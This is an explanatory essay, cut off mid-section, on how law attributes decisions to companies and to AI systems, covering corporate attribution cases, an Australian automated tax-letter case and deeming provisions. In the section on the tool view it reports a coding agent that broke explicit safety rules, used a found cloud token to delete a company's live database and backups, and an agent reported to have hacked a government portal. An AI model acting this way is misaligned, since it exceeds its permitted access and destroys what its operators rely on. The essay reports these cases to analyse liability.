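# When an AI system's output counts as a decision, and who answers for it

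## What attributing a decision means, and how the law does it for companies

Attributing an act, a decision or a state of mind means treating it, under a rule or by judgement, as belonging to a particular person, company or system. Courts have attributed acts and intentions to companies for more than a century, although a company has no mind of its own. Artificial intelligence (AI) raises a similar problem. Organisations now let software settle matters that staff used to settle, such as who gets a loan, what a letter to a customer promises, or whether to delete a file, and people commonly say that the system "decided". The description matters most when something goes wrong and somebody has to answer for it. Lawyers and philosophers have taken four main positions: that only people decide, that the organisation decides through its system, that the law should treat the system like an employee,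 and that some systems decide for themselves.

Suppose a woman applies to an online lender. A statistical model uses the figures on her form to estimate the chance that she will fail to repay. The lender's software compares that estimate with a cut-off that the credit department chose the year before. The estimate is too high, so the software sends her a refusal within seconds, without any employee having read her application.

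### Three senses of "the system decided"

In this case, the phrase may mean only that the model caused the refusal. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, suggest a test from legal theory under which something is a cause if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. The model's estimate passes this test, but so do the cut-off and the figures the applicant typed in. A power failure that wiped her form would also have prevented her from getting the loan, but nobody would say it had decided anything.

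A stronger claim is that the system selected among options in response to reasons. The lender could grant or refuse the loan, and the output depended on facts that bear on which was better. The applicant might have got the loan with a higher income or fewer missed payments. It is disputable whether this amounts to responding to reasons. A thermostat's output also varies with the relevant facts, and on some views a reason must be something the chooser understands as counting for or against an option.

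The phrase can also mean that the output has the authority of a decision. The refusal closes the application, and the woman must now complain or try elsewhere. It has this effect because the lender set up its business to treat the output as its answer. If a student ran a copy of the model at home on the same figures, the calculation would be identical, but nobody would have refused her application. An output can also have this authority without being based on reasons. If the lender's rules made a coin toss final, the toss would settle her application regardless of any fact about her.

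An output can be a decision in one of these senses but not in another, so two people can agree on everything that happened and still disagree about whether the system decided. One may be denying that software can weigh reasons, while the other is pointing out that the applicant has received her answer.

### Responsibility, accountability and liability

Responsibility means being properly subject to blame, punishment or a duty to repair the harm. Accountability means having to explain and justify an outcome to someone who can impose consequences, such as a regulator or a court. Liability is the legal consequence, such as damages, a fine or a conviction.

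Porter and colleagues use slightly different categories, following the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. They distinguish four senses of responsibility: being a cause of an event, having tasks or duties that go with a role, being open to legal sanction, and being morally responsible. They divide moral responsibility into being the author of an event and being open to moral sanction for it, and use "accountability" only for the latter. On their scheme, an AI system can be a cause and can have tasks, but it cannot have legal duties, because no legal system recognises it as a legal person, and it cannot be morally responsible, because it cannot choose not to act as it does. A company can be responsible in all of these senses. The claims about AI systems are assumptions of the framework, and the moral one is more open to challenge than the legal one.

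Attributing a decision establishes whose decision it was, but not who is to blame, accountable or liable for it. Suppose a lender refuses a loan, and everyone agrees that the refusal was the lender's own decision. If the applicant really was unable to repay, the lender deserves no blame. A complaints manager who had no part in the refusal may still have to explain it, and so is accountable for a decision somebody else made. Liability depends on the law in question. Some rules require proof of intent, others depend only on what happened, and a lawful refusal brings no liability. Establishing blame or damages therefore requires more facts, and usually a further rule.

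### The problem of the company's mind

Courts faced this problem with companies long before they faced it with software. *It Does the Crime But Not the Time* (Tigar, 1990) repeats the complaint of Baron Thurlow, an eighteenth-century Lord Chancellor, that nobody could expect a conscience of a corporation with no soul to damn and no body to kick. The difficulty is practical as well as philosophical, because most serious offences require *mens rea*, a guilty state of mind such as intent, knowledge or recklessness, and many civil claims also depend on what a party knew. *Metaphor and Metaphysics in Company Law* (Walker, 2015) describes attribution as the law's way of determining how far the state of mind of a controller, or sometimes of a much less powerful agent, counts as the company's. American and English judges developed attribution differently.

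### Respondeat superior in the United States

*Respondeat superior*, Latin for "let the master answer", began as a rule that employers must compensate people for harm their employees do in the course of their work. The US Supreme Court extended it to crime in *New York Central and Hudson River Railroad Company v. United States* (1909). The railroad had published a rate of 23 cents per 100 pounds for carrying sugar from New York to Detroit. Two of its traffic managers agreed by letter to refund 5 cents of this to keep a Detroit dealer from having its sugar shipped by water. The federal Elkins Act of 1903 made such rebates a crime. The trial court fined the assistant traffic manager $6,000 and the railroad $108,000.

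The railroad's lawyers objected that neither the board nor the stockholders had authorised the rebates, and that the fine would fall on innocent stockholders. The justices rejected these objections. Civil courts already made companies pay for wrongs that agents committed in the course of their employment, even against express orders, and the justices said that imputing a crime in the same way went "only a step farther". They saw no good reason not to charge a company with the "knowledge and purposes" of its agents when the crime consists in purposely doing what a statute forbids. They accepted that a company cannot by its nature commit some crimes. Their main argument was that prosecuting individuals alone had failed to stop rebates, because the companies took the benefit.

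The ruling was narrower than its later reputation, because the justices were applying a rule that Congress had written. The Elkins Act had a clause that treated an employee's act within the scope of employment as the act of the carrier. Thomas writes in *Corporate Criminal Law Is Too Broad* that lower courts then applied the rule to statutes without such a clause, and that by 1943 the Supreme Court considered explicit wording unnecessary. Tigar states the modern federal rule this way: a company is guilty if one or more employees commit all the elements of an offence while acting within the scope of their duties and intending to benefit the company. Thomas adds that courts have weakened the benefit condition almost to nothing, since it is now enough that the company could have benefited.

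Opponents of the broad rule, which makes a company answer even for junior employees its managers never met, say that the threat of punishment deters only people who can prevent the offence. They conclude that a company should answer only for what senior managers order or tolerate. Tigar replies that managers seldom calculate the costs of crime. They make many decisions ad hoc and look for the path of least trouble, and a company that answers for everyone has a motive to build a culture in which employees obey the law. He concedes that it is difficult to prove that any particular theory of corporate liability deters crime. His argument also does not fit well with the case that critics press hardest, in which the company is guilty even though management did everything it could to stop a rogue employee.

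### The identification doctrine in England

English judges chose a narrower rule for offences that require a state of mind. This rule, the identification doctrine, treats the state of mind of the people who direct a company as the company's own. The leading case is the House of Lords' *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd. v. Nattrass* (1971, usually cited by its 1972 law report). A poster at a Tesco shop in Northwich offered Radiant washing powder at 2s. 11d., a shilling off. When the reduced packs ran out, an assistant filled the shelf with ordinary ones at 3s. 11d. and did not tell the shop manager, Mr Clement, who wrote "all special offers O.K." in his record book without checking that shelf. A pensioner paid the full price and complained, and the magistrates fined Tesco £25 for giving a misleading indication of price.

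The issue was whether Tesco could rely on a statutory defence, not whether intent could be proved. The defence was open to anyone who could show that the offence was due to "another person" and that he himself had taken all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. The magistrates had found that Tesco trained and supervised its managers properly. But Clement had been careless, so the outcome depended on whether the law treated him as Tesco itself or as "another person".

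Lord Reid reasoned that a living person has a mind that can know, intend or be negligent, and hands to carry out his intentions. A corporation has neither, so it must act through living people. In his account, a person who is senior enough acts "as the company" rather than for it, and "his mind is the mind of the company". The board, the managing director and perhaps other superior officers are that senior. Subordinates who carry out orders are not, even if they have some discretion, unless the board has delegated part of its own functions to them with full freedom to act. Clement had a branch inspector, an area controller, a regional director and the board above him. He was therefore another person rather than the company itself, and Tesco won its appeal.

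The prosecution's lawyers had warned that the more remote an owner is from the shop floor, the harder it becomes to convict him, so a customer gets less protection in a chain store than in a village shop. An MP made the same complaint in Parliament a few weeks after the judgment, saying that nobody had expected a large firm to escape by blaming one of its managers (Hansard, 1971). The minister answered that the decision had not significantly affected the protection the statute gave. The complaint was still fair, because the person who runs the business is often the person who makes the mistake in a small firm, but seldom in a large one.

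### Meridian and the purpose of the rule

The Privy Council's *Meridian Global Funds Management Asia Ltd v Securities Commission* (1995), a final appeal from New Zealand to judges in London, changed how courts decide whose knowledge counts as a company's. Meridian was a Hong Kong investment company. Its chief investment officer, Koo, and a senior portfolio manager, Ng, used money it managed to help finance a takeover of a cash-rich New Zealand company, whose assets they and their associates planned to exploit. This briefly made Meridian a substantial holder of that company's shares. New Zealand law required such a holder to give notice once it knew it was one. Koo and Ng knew, but the board and the managing director did not, and Meridian gave no notice.

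The New Zealand Court of Appeal had found against Meridian by calling Koo its "directing mind and will", the traditional phrase of the identification doctrine. Lord Hoffmann, for the Privy Council, reached the same result without it. A court looks first to the company's constitution and general company law, under which a board vote, for instance, is the company's own act. It then looks to the ordinary rules of agency, under which employees and representatives bind the company. In exceptional cases, applying these rules would defeat a statute's purpose, and the court must then work out a special rule by asking whose act, knowledge or state of mind was meant to count as the company's under the statute. The disclosure law existed so that the market would learn quickly who was buying, so Meridian knew whatever was known by the person who bought the shares with its authority, whatever his rank.

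This method rests on Lord Hoffmann's view in *Meridian* that "there is in fact no such thing as the company as such", only the applicable rules. To say that a company cannot do something means that there is nobody whose doing it would count, under those rules, as the company's act. On this view, it is a mistake to search an organisation for the location of its mind.

A statute's purpose can affect whose knowledge counts as the company's, as a 1993 case recounted by Walker shows. A Tesco till attendant sold an "18"-rated video to a fourteen-year-old boy. The company had a defence if it neither knew nor had reasonable grounds to believe that he was under age. The court considered what the attendant knew, because a supermarket sells videos through its till staff and no director would ever see the customer. Tesco was convicted, although in 1971 it had escaped conviction under a different statute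 because a shop manager, who ranked above a till attendant, was too junior to be treated as the company.

A person's conduct can also count as the company's for one purpose but not for another. In *Jetivia v Bilta* (2015), a company sued its directors, alleging that they had used it to commit fraud. The UK Supreme Court did not let the defendants defeat the claim by treating that fraud as the company's own.

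*Meridian* has had less influence on crimes that require intent. In *R v St Regis Paper Co Ltd* (2011), the company's technical manager had dishonestly made false entries in an environmental record. The trial judge treated his state of mind as the company's because he was in charge of disposing of its waste. The Court of Appeal disagreed, holding that only the *Tesco* rule could make his intention the company's, and that he was not the company's directing mind and will.

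Parliament has since widened the rule. A 2023 statute had covered only economic crimes, but under section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, a company is guilty of any offence that a senior manager commits within his or her actual or apparent authority. The section has been in force since 29 June 2026, according to Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026). A senior manager is anyone with a significant role in running, or taking decisions about, the whole or a substantial part of the organisation's activities. Slaughter and May's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) points out that good compliance procedures are no defence and that the offence need not have been meant to benefit the company.

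### Direct and vicarious liability

In these cases, a company is liable either vicariously, for a wrong that remains somebody else's, or directly, for a wrong that the law treats as its own. Lord Reid drew this distinction in *Tesco* when he said of a director acting as the company: "There is no question of the company being vicariously liable." *Respondeat superior* is vicarious in origin and structure, even though an American court that applies it convicts the company of the crime itself. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Corporate Prosecutions*, guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, lists identification as "non-vicarious liability" and confines vicarious criminal liability mainly to strict-liability offences, which need no proof of *mens rea* and include some road traffic offences.

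The distinction affects what a claimant or prosecutor has to prove. For vicarious liability, they must show that someone other than the company committed the offence or civil wrong, and that this person had a connection to the company, such as employment. Direct liability doesn't require a guilty employee if the law allows the company's own conduct to count as the offence or wrong. For example, a company can breach a duty to keep its premises safe even if no single employee was at fault. But where an offence requires a state of mind, the English rules attribute a person's state of mind to the company, so the prosecutor again has to find an individual who had it.

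That search is hard in the lender's case. Suppose a law forbids lenders to knowingly reject applicants because of their ethnicity, and the model's refusals correlate with ethnicity. A data scientist chose the training data, a credit manager set the cut-off, and a director approved the launch. None of them considered this applicant, and perhaps none of them knew of the pattern. An American prosecutor would need to show that an employee committed the whole offence, and an English prosecutor would need to show that a directing mind or a senior manager did. *Meridian* gives judges more freedom to choose whose knowledge counts, but the rules Lord Hoffmann described still attribute the acts of natural persons to companies.

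Thomas argues that this is a growing defect of *respondeat superior*. The rule already fails where several employees each supply one element of a crime, and algorithmic decision-making makes it even harder to trace misconduct to one offender. He cites evidence that people blame an organisation most readily when the wrong is spread through it in this way. Some lawyers would combine what the different employees knew, under the collective knowledge doctrine, and others would treat the software itself as the employee. In the railroad, supermarket and investment company cases, somebody had agreed the rebate, neglected the shelf or bought the shares, and the court only had to decide whether that person counted as the company. If software took the step that mattered, a court applying either proposal would also have to decide whose act and whose state of mind, if anyone's, it could attribute to the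 company.

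## The view that a decision needs a human mind

One view is that only people make decisions. Software is a tool, and "the system decided" is shorthand for something people did with it. On this view, the online lender's credit department made the decision when it chose the cut-off, and the software only applied that choice to another form. An American regulator and an Australian court have both relied on the idea that a decision needs a human mind, but with opposite results for the organisation behind the software.

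### The case for treating AI as a tool

Supporters hold that deciding means weighing reasons. A loan officer who sees three missed payments can ask what caused them, learn that the applicant was in hospital, and conclude that they are poor evidence of how she will behave now. The officer can also doubt whether the cut-off suits her case, while the lender's model does not look into the missed payments or question the cut-off.

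This argument is stronger against a scoring model than against newer systems. A language model given the same application and a letter about the hospital stay can write several paragraphs for and against the loan, and its recommendation may change if the letter is missing. Supporters have to reply that this is not weighing reasons, because the model does not understand what it writes or has nothing at stake. That is a claim about what happens inside the model, and people who think some AI systems do decide will reject it.

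Another argument avoids this dispute by looking at what happens after a decision. People may have to justify their decisions and can lose money, a licence or a job if they cannot, whereas software has none of these to lose. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an incident in April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. A coding agent, which is an AI system that carries out programming tasks by operating other software, took about nine seconds to delete the storage volume that held the company's live database and its backups. The agent then generated a written confession listing the principles it had violated, but nobody could fine it or make it pay for the loss. This supports the claim that software cannot be liable, but it does not show that software cannot decide. A four-year-old can decide to push another child, even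 though no court would convict him.

Supporters also object that talk of machine decisions can draw attention away from the people behind the machine. An agent has access to a database because someone gave it a password, and it acts without confirmation because someone did not require it. Brinsa therefore calls autonomy "an engineered condition". If a company announces that its agent "went rogue", listeners may picture a disobedient employee and not ask who chose the model, who connected it to the database and who was supposed to be watching. This objection would hold even if software could weigh reasons, because it concerns how the description affects listeners rather than whether it is true.

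### Andrew Ferguson and the hammer

Andrew Ferguson chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. At a Reuters event in Austin, Texas, on 25 September 2026, he took a question about an OpenAI agent that, according to the company, had hacked an Australian government health portal. WCBM's *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (2026) gives the fullest version of his answer. He said that as long as he was chairman, he would resist "this anthropomorphizing of these tools", the idea "that they break loose, that they have wills and desires of their own".

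Ferguson's argument was factual as well as philosophical. He said that in many cases where companies had announced a loss of control, the audit trails (logs of what people asked for and what the system did) showed that the systems had followed instructions. He compared these announcements to a joke in which a man tells his computer to hack a website and is horrified when it reports that it has done so. He accepted that "agentic AI" can be a useful name for a new kind of tool, but concluded that the person who uses the tool "ought to suffer the consequences of his conduct."

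Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, reads Ferguson as accusing companies of using such language to shield themselves from liability for outcomes they caused. Zweifel-Keegan expects companies will now need logs of who authorised each task, what permissions they granted and what limits they enforced. Ferguson had the power to act on his remarks, and five days after he made them a senior FTC official confirmed an industry-wide probe into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI laboratories, according to BNN Bloomberg's *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Ferguson's remarks are still not law, as Brinsa points out, and no rule, statute or court ruling yet supports them.

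Ferguson's argument is convincing where the logs support it, but at PocketOS they would not. The company had given its agent explicit safety rules, and the agent broke them. While working in a test environment, it ran into a problem with its login credentials. It found an access token for the company's cloud provider in an unrelated file and, without being told to, used the token to delete the volume. Brinsa answers that the agent never exceeded the access people had left available to it, and that the cloud platform did not require anyone to confirm the deletion. On this view people are still responsible, but for carelessly leaving a dangerous power available rather than for ordering its use. A claimant would therefore have to prove different facts, and an offence that requires intent could not be proved.

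The hammer comparison also leaves open whether a tool's user or its maker should answer for harm. Ferguson has favoured the makers of general-purpose tools. In 2024 he dissented when the FTC penalised Rytr, an AI writing service that could generate fake consumer reviews. According to Brinsa, Ferguson holds that the provider of a product with lawful uses is at fault only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use it to break the law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent takes a harder line on makers. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is for creators to be liable for what they build. Both men treat AI as a product under human control, but Ferguson would look first to the user and Bessent to the maker.

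A more serious difficulty is that if only people can have intentions, and no person had the relevant one, then no one has committed an offence that requires it. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, raised this problem at a Senate subcommittee hearing that Zweifel-Keegan describes. Ohm agreed with Ferguson that an agent's actions are not independent of its creators. But the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking statute, applies to a person who intentionally gains access to a computer, and it is hard to find such a person when an agent broke in while pursuing some other goal. Stanciuc repeats a similar warning that Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, gave Bloomberg that existing law might hold nobody liable when an agent does something that would be a crime if a human did it.

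A supporter of the tool view can accept this and ask for laws that do not depend on intent. Stanciuc describes two such proposals. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable for failing to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities, and a draft from Representative Lori Trahan would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Ferguson and Bessent both prefer to rely on existing law. That preference is harder to defend if the tool view is right, because laws that depend on human intent would not cover cases where no human had that intent.

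### Pintarich's tax debt

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a Federal Court of Australia case, the requirement of a human mind helped the organisation that had used the software. Joseph Pintarich had failed to file his tax returns on time for four years. On 10 November 2014 the Australian Taxation Office sent him a statement of account for A$1,156,787.72, of which about $821,000 was tax and about $335,000 was interest. The office can waive such interest, and Pintarich's accountant asked it to waive all of it. The request went to Ian Celantano, an officer in Hobart.

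Celantano and Pintarich spoke by telephone in early December and understood their agreement differently. Celantano wrote in a note of the call that Pintarich was to pay the tax in full "whilst we consider" the interest. Pintarich remembered Celantano saying that if he paid by February, "it will all be over and done with". He asked for the agreement in writing so that he could take it to his bank.

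On 8 December the office sent him a letter under the name of a Deputy Commissioner. Celantano had typed some details into one of the office's hundreds of computer templates. The system generated the letter and sent it from another location, and Celantano did not read it. In the letter, the office agreed to accept, by 30 January 2015, a lump sum of $839,115.43, which it described as a "payout figure" that included an estimated amount of interest. The sum was $17,352.68 more than the tax alone. Celantano later testified that the sentence about interest should not have been there and that he could not explain how it got in.

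Pintarich's bank lent him the money because of the letter, and he paid in full on the last permitted day. In February Celantano told the accountant that he was still reviewing the request to waive the interest. In May the office refused nearly all of the request and demanded a further $344,604.90. It told Pintarich in August that it had issued the December letter in error, and a year and a half after the letter it agreed to waive part of the interest. Pintarich argued in court that on 8 December 2014 the office had used its power to waive the interest, and that it could not later use that power differently. The case therefore depended on whether anyone had made a decision that day.

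### A mental process and an outward act

Pintarich lost before a single judge and then, by two votes to one, on appeal. The two judges in the majority, Moshinsky and Derrington, agreed with him that the letter's natural meaning was that $839,115.43 would settle both the tax and the interest. But in their view a decision to waive interest requires a "mental process of reaching a conclusion" as well as "an objective manifestation" of that conclusion. The letter could supply only the second. Celantano had not made up his mind about the interest, partly because he wrongly believed he had no authority to waive more than $75,000. He had decided to give Pintarich until 30 January to pay the tax, but the majority treated that as a separate matter.

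The majority in *Pintarich* took the two elements from *Semunigus*, a 1999 refugee case. A tribunal member had signed his decision and handed it to the registry, and further submissions arrived later the same day. Everyone accepted that he had reached a conclusion, but they disputed whether he had done enough outwardly to make it final. The majority acknowledged that their own case raised the reverse problem, an outward act without a conclusion, but saw no reason not to apply the same description.

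The majority also accepted that the description might not suit every issue. In a 2015 case from Western Australia, two organisations had applied to hold polo tournaments on the same beach on the same day. The court held that when the shire council gave one of them a permit, it also decided to refuse the other, although nobody had considered a refusal. The majority distinguished this case because its facts were unusual and it concerned a right to have a decision reviewed. Even so, the judges in that case found a decision to refuse based on what the council did, without requiring that anyone had thought about it.

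Justice Kerr, dissenting, would have applied an approach of that kind to Pintarich. He asked whether the act fell within the agency's normal practices and whether it "would be understood by the world at large as being a decision". Celantano was handling a request that the office had given him as part of his ordinary job, he had the authority to grant it, and Pintarich had no reason in the circumstances to suspect that the letter might be a mistake. Kerr compared the case to an officer who dictates a letter and signs the typed copy without checking it for errors. Even if the copy contained an error, the officer would clearly have made a decision. A court order is also a decision even if it doesn't express what the judge meant, and there are procedures for correcting it. Kerr did set a limit, accepting that someone who received a tax demand from a dog catcher could safely ignore it.

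Kerr thought it artificial for the tax office to stand by the payment date in the letter but disown the sentence about interest. He also doubted the majority's claim that such mix-ups were "unlikely to arise very often". He wrote that government departments already relied on automated systems for bulk decisions, and that the expectation that a person reaches a conclusion before an agency announces one was fast becoming "an artefact of the past".

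Kerr treated the letter as the Deputy Commissioner's decision, not the computer's, because an authorised officer had caused it to go out in the Deputy Commissioner's name. Someone who believes that only people decide could accept his test, which changes only what counts in law as evidence of what a person has decided. The system in the case was also not an AI system in the current sense. It filled in a form letter, and an officer who knew the file had started the process. If the human contribution was too small for a decision there, it is smaller still when the lender's software refuses an applicant whom no employee has heard of.

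### What the tax office gained

Under the majority's rule, the tax office could keep pursuing interest that its own letter had described as settled. The majority conceded that people might see this as unfair and that it could leave taxpayers unsure whether they could rely on official letters. They were somewhat reassured that an agency would usually need evidence that a letter did not reflect a real conclusion. This is a weak safeguard, because the main witness to what an officer was thinking is the officer, who works for the party that benefits. Celantano's notes from the time supported him, but another officer might have kept none. The loss may also fall on outsiders. Kerr pointed out that the bank, which was not a party to the case, had lent money in reliance on the letter.

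Some facts favoured the tax office. It sent Pintarich another statement of account three days after the letter and two more in January, all showing that interest was still accruing, and the Deputy Commissioner later argued that these should have alerted him. *Pintarich* also leaves open whether a taxpayer can hold an agency to an automated letter on some other ground. At the appeal hearing, the judges asked whether Pintarich wished to argue that the letter was a binding contract, or that the office was estopped, meaning that it could not go back on a statement he had relied on. He did, but all three judges held that it was too late, since the office might have called other evidence if it had known of these arguments at trial.

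Australia's highest court, the High Court, refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018 (Huggins, 2018, *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*). When a senator then asked how taxpayers could trust the tax office's letters, one of its commissioners agreed that the episode was not a good look and said the office would take steps to make its computer-generated letters reliable. Huggins considers the refusal a missed opportunity and fears that people harmed by errors in automated processes will have few ways to get them corrected.

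The ruling is a serious problem for the tool view. Ferguson reasons that because software has no will of its own, the people who start it must answer for what it does. The majority reasoned that because no officer had reached a conclusion, the office had not decided. Both treat a human mind as essential, but Ferguson looks for anyone who put the tool to work, while the majority looked for someone who had thought about the particular question. Organisations usually automate a task so that nobody has to think about each case. If a decision requires someone to have done that thinking, the more an organisation automates, the fewer decisions it makes and the less it has to justify.

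The rule can occasionally help an individual. Someone who received an automated demand for money, as many people did under the Australian welfare scheme known as Robodebt, might argue that nobody had decided they owed it. But this argument would help only people who want to escape an output, and the rule would leave those who had relied on one, as Pintarich did, with nothing to hold the agency to.

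### Deeming provisions

Legislatures can avoid this result with a deeming provision, which treats a computer's output as a decision made by a named office-holder or body. Kerr cited an early example, section 66 of the Business Names Registration Act 2011, which treats a computer program's decisions as those of a government agency. Huggins refers to a journalist's 2017 count of 29 provisions, covering 11 federal agencies, that authorise computers to make decisions on behalf of the responsible officer.

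The Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts Australia's federal bills, sets out its current drafting practice in *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making*, last updated on 5 March 2026. Under the guidance, a system needs express legislative authority to make administrative decisions under legislation. The statute must also nominate "a natural person", by position or title, who has ultimate responsibility for the decision. Drafters typically do this by providing that a decision made by operation of the system "is taken to be made by the nominated person".

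Suppose a registrar's system rejects a proposed business name. Under a clause of this kind, the applicant can challenge the rejection as the registrar's own decision, even if the registrar never considered it. The applicant no longer has to prove that an officer reached a conclusion, which Pintarich failed to do.

Such a clause might not have helped Pintarich himself. A deeming provision covers decisions that an agency has authorised a system to make, and the tax office had set up its template to write letters, not to waive interest. A judge could still have found that the stray sentence was a clerical error and not a decision by operation of the system. The power to waive interest also applied only where the Commissioner was "satisfied" of matters such as whether special circumstances made a waiver fair and reasonable. A legislature that wanted software to exercise this power would have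 to provide for how that requirement is met, as well as for the decision itself.

The guidance deals with this problem by separating decisions that rest on objective criteria from those that call for judgement, such as whether someone is a fit and proper person, has made reasonable efforts, or should get a licence. Agencies should consult the Attorney-General's Department before they ask for a clause that covers the second kind. Senate committees will check whether a proposed system would apply fixed criteria inflexibly to matters that should be considered on their individual merits. The guidance urges caution about automating decisions that call for judgement but does not prohibit it, and it states that it is not official policy.

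### Whether deeming meets the objection

A deeming provision is a legal fiction, like the Elkins Act clause that treated a railroad employee's act as the railroad's own. The nominated person has usually not seen the file. Because the statute nominates a position, he may not have been in office when the agency installed the system. It would be strange to blame him for a particular refusal, although he may deserve blame for keeping a system he knew was unreliable.

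The registrar can still be accountable, but how useful that is depends on the kind of decision. If the system rejected an applicant's business name because an identical one was already on the register, the registrar can look up the rule and the entry and explain the rejection completely, even if nobody considered her case at the time. If the system rejected her as not a fit and proper person, he may be unable to say why. He can examine her application now and form his own opinion, but that would be a new decision and would not explain the old one.

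Deeming therefore meets the objection that software cannot be held accountable, because it makes someone accountable for the decision, but it does not meet the objection that software cannot weigh reasons. The second objection matters little where a rule leaves almost nothing to weigh. Where the law calls for judgement, the applicant has someone to challenge, but still nobody has considered her case. A right to have a person substitute a fresh decision would help. The guidance assumes that some statutes will provide this right, but leaves drafters to settle whether the applicant can then have the new decision reviewed.

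The wording of these clauses also weakens the argument about shielding. The clauses refer to systems "making" decisions, language Ferguson would resist, but they still hold a person responsible. Whether such language shields anyone seems to depend on the rule that accompanies it.

The guidance does not consistently require a human being. It states that the nominee must be a natural person, but then lists the usual choices as the minister, a senior official such as the head of the department, or, where a body has its own legal personality, "the entity itself". A statutory corporation, like the software, is not a natural person. A clause that names one makes the output the organisation's own decision without requiring that anyone in it considered the case.

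## The view that the output is the organisation's own decision

A statute can deem a computer's output to be the organisation's own decision. Some lawyers would reach the same result without one. They regard software as part of how an organisation thinks and acts, like its committees, forms and standing instructions. When the online lender's software refuses an applicant, the lender has refused her, whether or not anyone read her form. Supporters of this view need not believe that the software has a mind, and they can agree with Ferguson that it is only a tool. They disagree with the majority in *Pintarich*, who held that there is no decision unless an officer has reached a conclusion.

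It is fairly easy to accept that the lender refused the loan, but harder to say what the lender knew or intended if nobody who worked there knew or intended anything relevant. Many laws depend on that knowledge or intent. Two legal scholars, Mihailis Diamantis in the United States and Elise Bant in Australia, have proposed ways of answering this question.

### The extended corporate mind

Diamantis (2020), in *The Extended Corporate Mind*, starts from the extended mind thesis, a theory in the philosophy of mind which holds that a mind includes any system that sufficiently assists thought, even one outside the head. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who proposed it in 1998, imagined a man called Otto who has memory loss and writes what he learns in a notebook. He always carries it, finds things in it easily and trusts what he reads there. They argued that Otto believes a museum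 is at the address written in his notebook even before he looks it up, because the notebook does for him what memory does for other people.

Diamantis adapts this to companies. A company keeps facts on its servers and uses algorithms to choose who gets a loan or which shares to buy. These systems help it to recall and decide, as its employees' memories and judgement once did. An algorithm therefore counts as part of the company's thinking when it does this kind of work in a role that an employee would otherwise fill. The law should sometimes treat the company as if it "knows" the information on its servers and "intends" the decisions its automated systems reach. A court would work out which state of mind to attribute by asking what it would conclude about the company if employees had behaved in the same way.

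Suppose a bank's trading algorithm buys shares on the basis of confidential information. If an employee had knowingly done this for the bank, an American court could convict the bank under *respondeat superior*, but the bank may avoid conviction if the algorithm did it and no employee knew. Diamantis worries that this gives companies a reason to replace staff with software before they have tested it properly. His rule would remove this incentive, because a court would treat the bank the same way in both cases.

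One objection is that Otto has a mind for the notebook to extend, whereas a company has only its staff and systems. But Diamantis writes that the law should treat companies "as if" they know and intend things, and a court can adopt that rule without believing that a server is literally part of a mind. Such a rule is consistent with Lord Hoffmann's account in *Meridian*, on which there is no company apart from the rules.

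The comparison with employees causes more trouble in practice, because people who behave the same way can have different states of mind. Loan officers who refuse more applicants from one ethnic group may be prejudiced, or they may be applying an income test without noticing its effect. A court can question them and read their emails to find out which. If the lender's software produces the same refusals, the court has to choose which kind of officer to compare it with, and that choice settles the case. Companies also store far more information than they use, so a court would need a way to tell which of it the company knows. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) proposes formal metrics of corporate knowledge for this purpose, which companies could record for audit and courts could examine.

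### Systems intentionality

Bant's *Catching the corporate conscience* (2022) proposes that a company's state of mind is manifest in the systems, policies and practices it actually operates. This theory, which she calls systems intentionality, does not rely on imaginary employees. She gives the example of a cook following a recipe. Anyone watching can see that the cook means to make a cake and knows what flour is, without knowing anything else about the cook. This holds even if a programmable food processor carries out some of the steps. A company has no natural memory, and its staff make mistakes and leave, so it needs systems to pursue any purpose over time. Bant claims that these systems both embody and reveal the company's intentions, so a court has to interpret the system but does not have to guess at a mind behind it.

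Bant uses this idea to attribute intention, knowledge and recklessness to companies. A system is a way of doing something, so a company that adopts and runs one intends the conduct that the system consists of. The company also knows the main features that the system needs to work. It can also be said to intend a particular result if the system is apt to produce that result and "always or usually" does. The company is reckless if it unreasonably continues despite an obvious risk, or despite repeated harm that it does nothing to detect or repair.

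Suppose the cook claims to be following a cake recipe but produces pancakes. The first few times, this may be a mistake. Once the cook has been selling pancakes for a while, the cook clearly means to make them. Bant therefore looks at the system a company really runs, which may differ from the one in its manual. She accepts that genuine errors happen, such as when an employee presses the wrong button or a programmer miscopies a design into code, but a company that relies on such an error has to produce evidence of it.

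Bant, in *Rethinking Public Responsibility* (2024), applies the theory to Australian financial firms that charged "fees for no service". Some had automated systems that kept taking life insurance payments from customers' accounts after the customers had died. Officers told a public inquiry that they had not personally known about this, and the firms blamed "systems errors". Bant replies that a firm selling life insurance knows that its customers may die, and that a firm taking money from accounts knows it needs authority to do so. These firms had set their systems to keep taking payments until somebody intervened, and had no working process to make sure somebody did. She concludes that they took the money knowingly. Like Ferguson, she calls automated systems mere tools, but she does so to draw attention to the organisation.

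### Productivity Partners and the removed safeguards

The most important judicial support for Bant's theory comes from the High Court of Australia's *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024). Productivity Partners ran Captain Cook College, which offered vocational courses that students could pay for through a government loan programme. The college could claim a student's fees from the government if the student was still enrolled on a set date. It knew there was a risk that people would be enrolled without realising it, or on courses that did not suit them, but it removed the safeguards against this from its enrolment process.

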